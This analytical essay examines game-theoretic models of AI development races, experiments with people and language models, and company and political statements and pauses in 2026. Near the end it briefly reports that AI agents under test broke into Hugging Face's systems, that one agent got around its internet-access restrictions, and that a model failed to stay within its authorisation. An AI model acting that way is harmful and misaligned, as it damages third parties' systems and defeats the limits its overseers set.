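All of these methods put the goal and the costs on one scale, which is usually built by asking what risks someone would accept. Rios Insua and colleagues asked the company in their study what certain loss would be as bad as an even chance of losing €7 million or nothing. The company answered €2.66 million. The researchers describe the company as risk-averse, but its answer implies the opposite, since the gamble loses €3.5 million on average. If a business can give such a puzzling answer about money, estimates of what a government would risk for national survival deserve less confidence.

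States take risks with their survival, which suggests that they place a finite value on it. If a leader accepts a 1 percent risk of national destruction for a goal worth 10, the loss from destruction must be less than 1,000 on the same scale. But if the leader believed that the risk was only 0.1 percent, the limit is 10,000. The original inference problem therefore remains, because the limit varies tenfold depending on what the leader believed about the risk.

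Treating survival as infinitely valuable does not help. Any action with the slightest chance of saving the state would then justify any finite loss, and a 1 percent chance of survival would have the same infinite value as a 90 percent chance. A modeller can instead rank survival first and use other goals only to break ties. That rule would require a state to give up any amount of wealth for the smallest reduction in the risk to its survival, which no government does.

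Ideology raises a different difficulty because some people value the attempt as well as the result. Suppose an actor values success at 60, thinks it has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and values the attempt itself at 40. The action is worth 52 to the actor before costs, so it goes ahead at an expected cost of 30. An observer who ignored the value of trying would conclude that the actor valued success at 150 or more. The observer might then invest in defences to reduce the actor's chance of success, but the actor would go ahead even with no chance, because the value of the attempt alone exceeds the expected cost.

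The loss of humanity's future can dominate a calculation. If winning a race is worth 100 and losing all future generations is worth −1,000,000, an added risk of that loss above 0.01 percent outweighs even a certain win. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely, so the conclusion depends on the value assigned to future generations.

Leaving the future out of a model is also a modeling choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster. They compare this to how economists measure the risk of death people will accept for higher consumption. Such a firm would accept up to a 50 percent risk of disaster to double its profits.

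### Can observers take stated risk estimates at face value?

The heads of AI companies sometimes say how likely they think a disaster is, which would give the model one of its unknown values. But these statements are also easy to make insincerely. A company might exaggerate the danger to make its technology seem powerful or to win rules that burden its competitors, or play it down to reassure investors and avoid regulation.

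A statement is evidence of what the speaker believes only if people with different beliefs would make it at different rates. Suppose an observer thinks a chief executive is equally likely to believe the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent. If 80 percent of executives who believe it is 10 percent say so, and 40 percent of those who believe it is 1 percent also say it is 10, hearing the claim raises the probability that the executive believes it from 50 to 67 percent. If both groups made the claim equally often, the probability would stay at 50 percent.

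Racing does not prove that an executive's stated fear of disaster is insincere, because the executive may think that holding back alone would do little to prevent it. Suppose racing is worth 20 to a company before it counts the risk of disaster. If racing adds 10 percentage points to that risk, a company that races must put its loss from a disaster at less than 200. But if the company expects its rivals to create most of the danger anyway, and its own racing adds only 1 point, it may race even if it puts that loss at almost 2,000.

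Sincere estimates can also be badly wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) cite forecasts of extreme risks from AI in which the 75th-percentile estimate is about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate. A leader's sincere estimate helps predict what that leader will do, but it is weak evidence of the true danger.

Choices that put money at stake reveal more. A company that accepts a liability of 1,000 for an extra profit of 50 must think it has less than a 5 percent chance of having to pay. This inference works for accidents that the company and the courts would survive, but not for human extinction.

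## Do people, AI models and AI companies behave as the models predict?

Experiments make it easier to see whether players respond to payoffs as a theory predicts, because the researcher sets the payoffs instead of inferring them. Two recent experiments, one with people and one with language models, use versions of a game that *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced to study AI races.

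### A race in which success is copied

Two companies race over many rounds, and each chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development costs 1 and moves a company forward one step, while unsafe development costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. The companies share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. Unsafe development also carries a private risk of a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned. This risk rises with the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development, up to a fixed maximum.

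Each company in a simulated population of 100 follows a simple strategy rather than working out an equilibrium. Now and then it compares its payoff with another company's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Han and colleagues include companies that are always safe, companies that are always unsafe, and conditionally safe companies, which start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

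In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round, so the next table leaves that income out. If the prize is 10,000 and a safe company needs 100 rounds to win it, the prize is worth 100 per round. Two unsafe companies finish in two thirds of the time, so they earn more per round unless a setback occurs.

| What the two companies do | Maximum risk 20% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
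|---|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It is unsafe, the other is safe | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| It is safe, the other is unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are unsafe | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is 60 percent and an assurance game when it is 90 percent. If safe and unsafe companies are equally common, a safe company earns 25 on average, and an unsafe one earns more until the risk reaches 78 percent. Two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones once the risk is above 33 percent. Unsafe development therefore spreads between 33 and 78 percent, even though the companies would earn more if all were safe. In general, the lower limit is 1 − 1/*s* and the upper limit is 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of unsafe development.

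Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk is below the lower limit. They measure social welfare as the companies' average payoff, so this conclusion is true only if the public bears none of the damage.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's income. Companies then earn more if all develop safely than if all develop unsafely only when the risk is above 50 percent, but conditionally safe companies already outcompete unsafe ones at a risk of 25 percent. Between those figures, companies stay safe even though they would earn more if they all took risks, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take risks. However, their payoff formula leaves out the risk that a conditionally safe company runs when it copies an unsafe rival. Including it would raise the lower figure to 50 percent and remove this reason for encouraging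 risk.

Monitoring works better in long races too. If inspectors catch a company, it loses that round's income, which hardly matters if it is about to win an enormous prize. In a long race, if inspectors catch half of all unsafe rounds, always-safe companies outcompete always-unsafe ones at any level of risk.

With five companies instead of two, the upper limit in a short race rises from 78 to 94 percent, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

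### Companies with many rivals

Every company in that population is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the companies on networks instead, so that each races against its neighbours and copies only them. The results barely change on a regular grid, where each company has four neighbours. When a few companies have very many connections and most have few, unsafe development becomes less common in short races but more common in long ones, sometimes even where safe development would bring a higher payoff.

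Well-connected companies greatly influence the others. In one long race among 1,000 companies, making the best-connected one permanently safe was usually enough to make all the others safe. In short races, more well-connected companies had to be made safe this way, but still only a small minority.

This result depends on adding up a company's payoffs from all its races, which makes well-connected companies look very successful and worth copying. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each company's payoff by its number of rivals, the network made little difference. The frontier AI industry also has only a handful of leading companies, too few for strategies to spread as they would in a large population. Nor can companies learn by imitation from a setback that nobody survives.

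### People playing for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of strangers play a version of the game online. Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed it. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Only the winner, or both players if they tied, could suffer a setback and lose their earnings.

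The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. These are one player's expected payoffs if both stick to a single choice throughout:

| What the two players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One is unsafe, the other is safe (unsafe player's payoff) | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| One is unsafe, the other is safe (safe player's payoff) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
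| Both are unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the risk is 60 or 90 percent, a pair loses more than half its earnings if both players always make the unsafe choice. Yet from the second round on, people made the unsafe choice 56 percent of the time at both of those levels, compared with 64 percent of the time when the risk was 10 percent.

Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would make safer choices at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people who like risk would behave differently from those who do not. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent treatment after the first results differed from their theory. The higher share of unsafe choices in that treatment was only just statistically significant in the main sample.

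One reason for the weak effect of risk may be that players could mix safe and unsafe moves. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins. Even in the 90 percent treatment, that move carries only a 10 percent risk and raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99, so the danger comes from how a rival might react.

People's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just made one, after controlling for their own last move and position. This pattern fits a conditional strategy and supports the assumption in several models that competitors respond to each other. But the analysis was exploratory, and each player's moves also depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

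The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the simplest analysis that includes position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. Falling behind was associated with unsafe choices only in a more detailed analysis, and mainly after both players had been safe in the previous round. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because unsafe moves put a player ahead.

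Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model that reproduces the overall pattern, but only when imitation is very unreliable. In the best-fitting version, a strategy that earns 50 units more has a 62 percent chance of being copied, instead of a near-certain one. Because they chose the strategies and fitted the model after seeing the data, the match is not an independent test.

### Language models in the same race

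In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 56 percent for people.

The next table compares the shares at each level of risk for people, five of the models, and the evolutionary theory with reliable imitation.

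| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the AI models shows the sharp drop that the theory predicts between 60 and 90 percent. The Gemini models respond to risk in the expected direction, but the two GPT models hardly respond.

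Claude Opus 5 does switch sharply, but at a lower risk. It was unsafe almost every time at 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent, and its average of 33 percent implies it was also safe at 60 percent. This behavior would earn the most for two players who could choose only between being always safe and always unsafe, and who knew they would choose alike. A model playing its own copy is in roughly that position, whereas the people were playing strangers. Claude Opus 5 might therefore behave differently against another company's model.

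People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues grouped the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but responded much less to its opponent's last move. A simulation that uses one language model to represent many different companies could therefore get the average right and still miss how a race develops.

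Instructions that described a company's executive as willing to take risks, rather than cautious, raised AI models' share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

How well language models understand the game is also uncertain. Pham and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven they compared. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Larger models may do much better, but five of the seven were small, cheap versions. Pham and colleagues describe all their results as exploratory.

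### From a private setback to a shared disaster

In both experiments, a player who loses the race is safe from the setback. Losing would offer no protection from a disaster that hits everyone, which could make people more or less willing to race than they were in the experiments.

In the 60 percent treatment, under the same assumption that each player is either always safe or always unsafe, a player should be safe only if at least 68 percent sure that the other will be. If a setback to either player wiped out both players' earnings, and two unsafe players could each cause one independently, mutual racing would be worth 11 instead of 27. The player would then need to be only 46 percent sure.

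Han and colleagues instead assume that an unsafe company's setback also harms a safe rival, but that two unsafe companies are no more dangerous to each other than before. The player in the example would then have to be 71 percent sure. A shared danger therefore discourages racing if a second racer adds to it. Otherwise it encourages racing, because caution no longer protects anyone.

Neither experiment tested this. The participants were also ordinary internet users who stood to lose a few pounds, and they knew the exact risk. Their behaviour is evidence that people match a rival's risky moves even when doing so is costly, but it is weak evidence of how a company's board would treat a small, disputed chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

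Role-playing exercises are closer to real decisions, but researchers don't control the payoffs. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. Races tended to be destabilising, and players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. These findings are the observations of the people who ran the sessions, and players who know the game is about AI risk may act out the story they expect.

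### What companies and politicians said in 2026

Real companies have much more at stake, but outsiders see mostly their statements. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

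This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since a leader in that model can choose complete safety without risking defeat only if its lead is large enough. The change had no immediate downside for Anthropic and removed a possible future one. It also shows that rivals cannot rely much on a promise that a company is free to rewrite.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what other companies did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

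Altman's reply resembles the conditional strategies in the experiments. The choice of commitment also fits Fudenberg and Koh's theory of joint pacing, in which evaluators help because they let rivals see hidden progress sooner. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and neither company promised to slow down alone. Their statements are therefore consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

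Political pressure is another explanation. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI shortly before the essay appeared, and OpenAI had just called for mandatory national rules. A company that expects regulation has reason to volunteer for a mild form of it first.

A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Roussel and colleagues' model would predict this position from a company that thinks it is behind, because a pause would preserve its rivals' lead. The position would fit equally well with a company that considers the risk small.

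President Trump said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". On September 29, the day he signed the voluntary White House Accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI. A president's main rival is China, and it is unclear from his words whether he expects China to race even if the US slows down or thinks a disaster unlikely. He was also speaking to voters and investors.

### What companies gave up

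OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence because they delayed its own work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28.

On September 20 another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and soon paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

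The simplest preemption game predicts that OpenAI would release its next model anyway. Choi and colleagues' model of liable firms fits better, because OpenAI itself risked lawsuits, investigations and lost customers if its agents broke into more systems. OpenAI also lost less by holding the model back because it already had a strong product on sale, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing on September 3.

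These pauses do not show that OpenAI was pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, because it acted after failures of its own security and did not make the pauses depend on what rivals did. In August, The Business Times also described OpenAI as heading for a stock market listing. That could give it reasons both to pause and to release, since investors might punish either another break-in or a missing product.

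Meta opposed a general slowdown, but its chief executive, Zuckerberg, said it had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If true, this was costly restraint. He used it as evidence that companies can be careful without an agreement. Private losses can make a company careful, but only to the extent that it bears the harm itself.

If AI companies were matching each other's pace, the others should slow down when one does. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, at first with restricted access. Both launches are weak evidence of how the two companies responded to OpenAI's September pause, because they had probably planned them well before it. Release dates are also a poor measure of how fast companies are developing capabilities internally.
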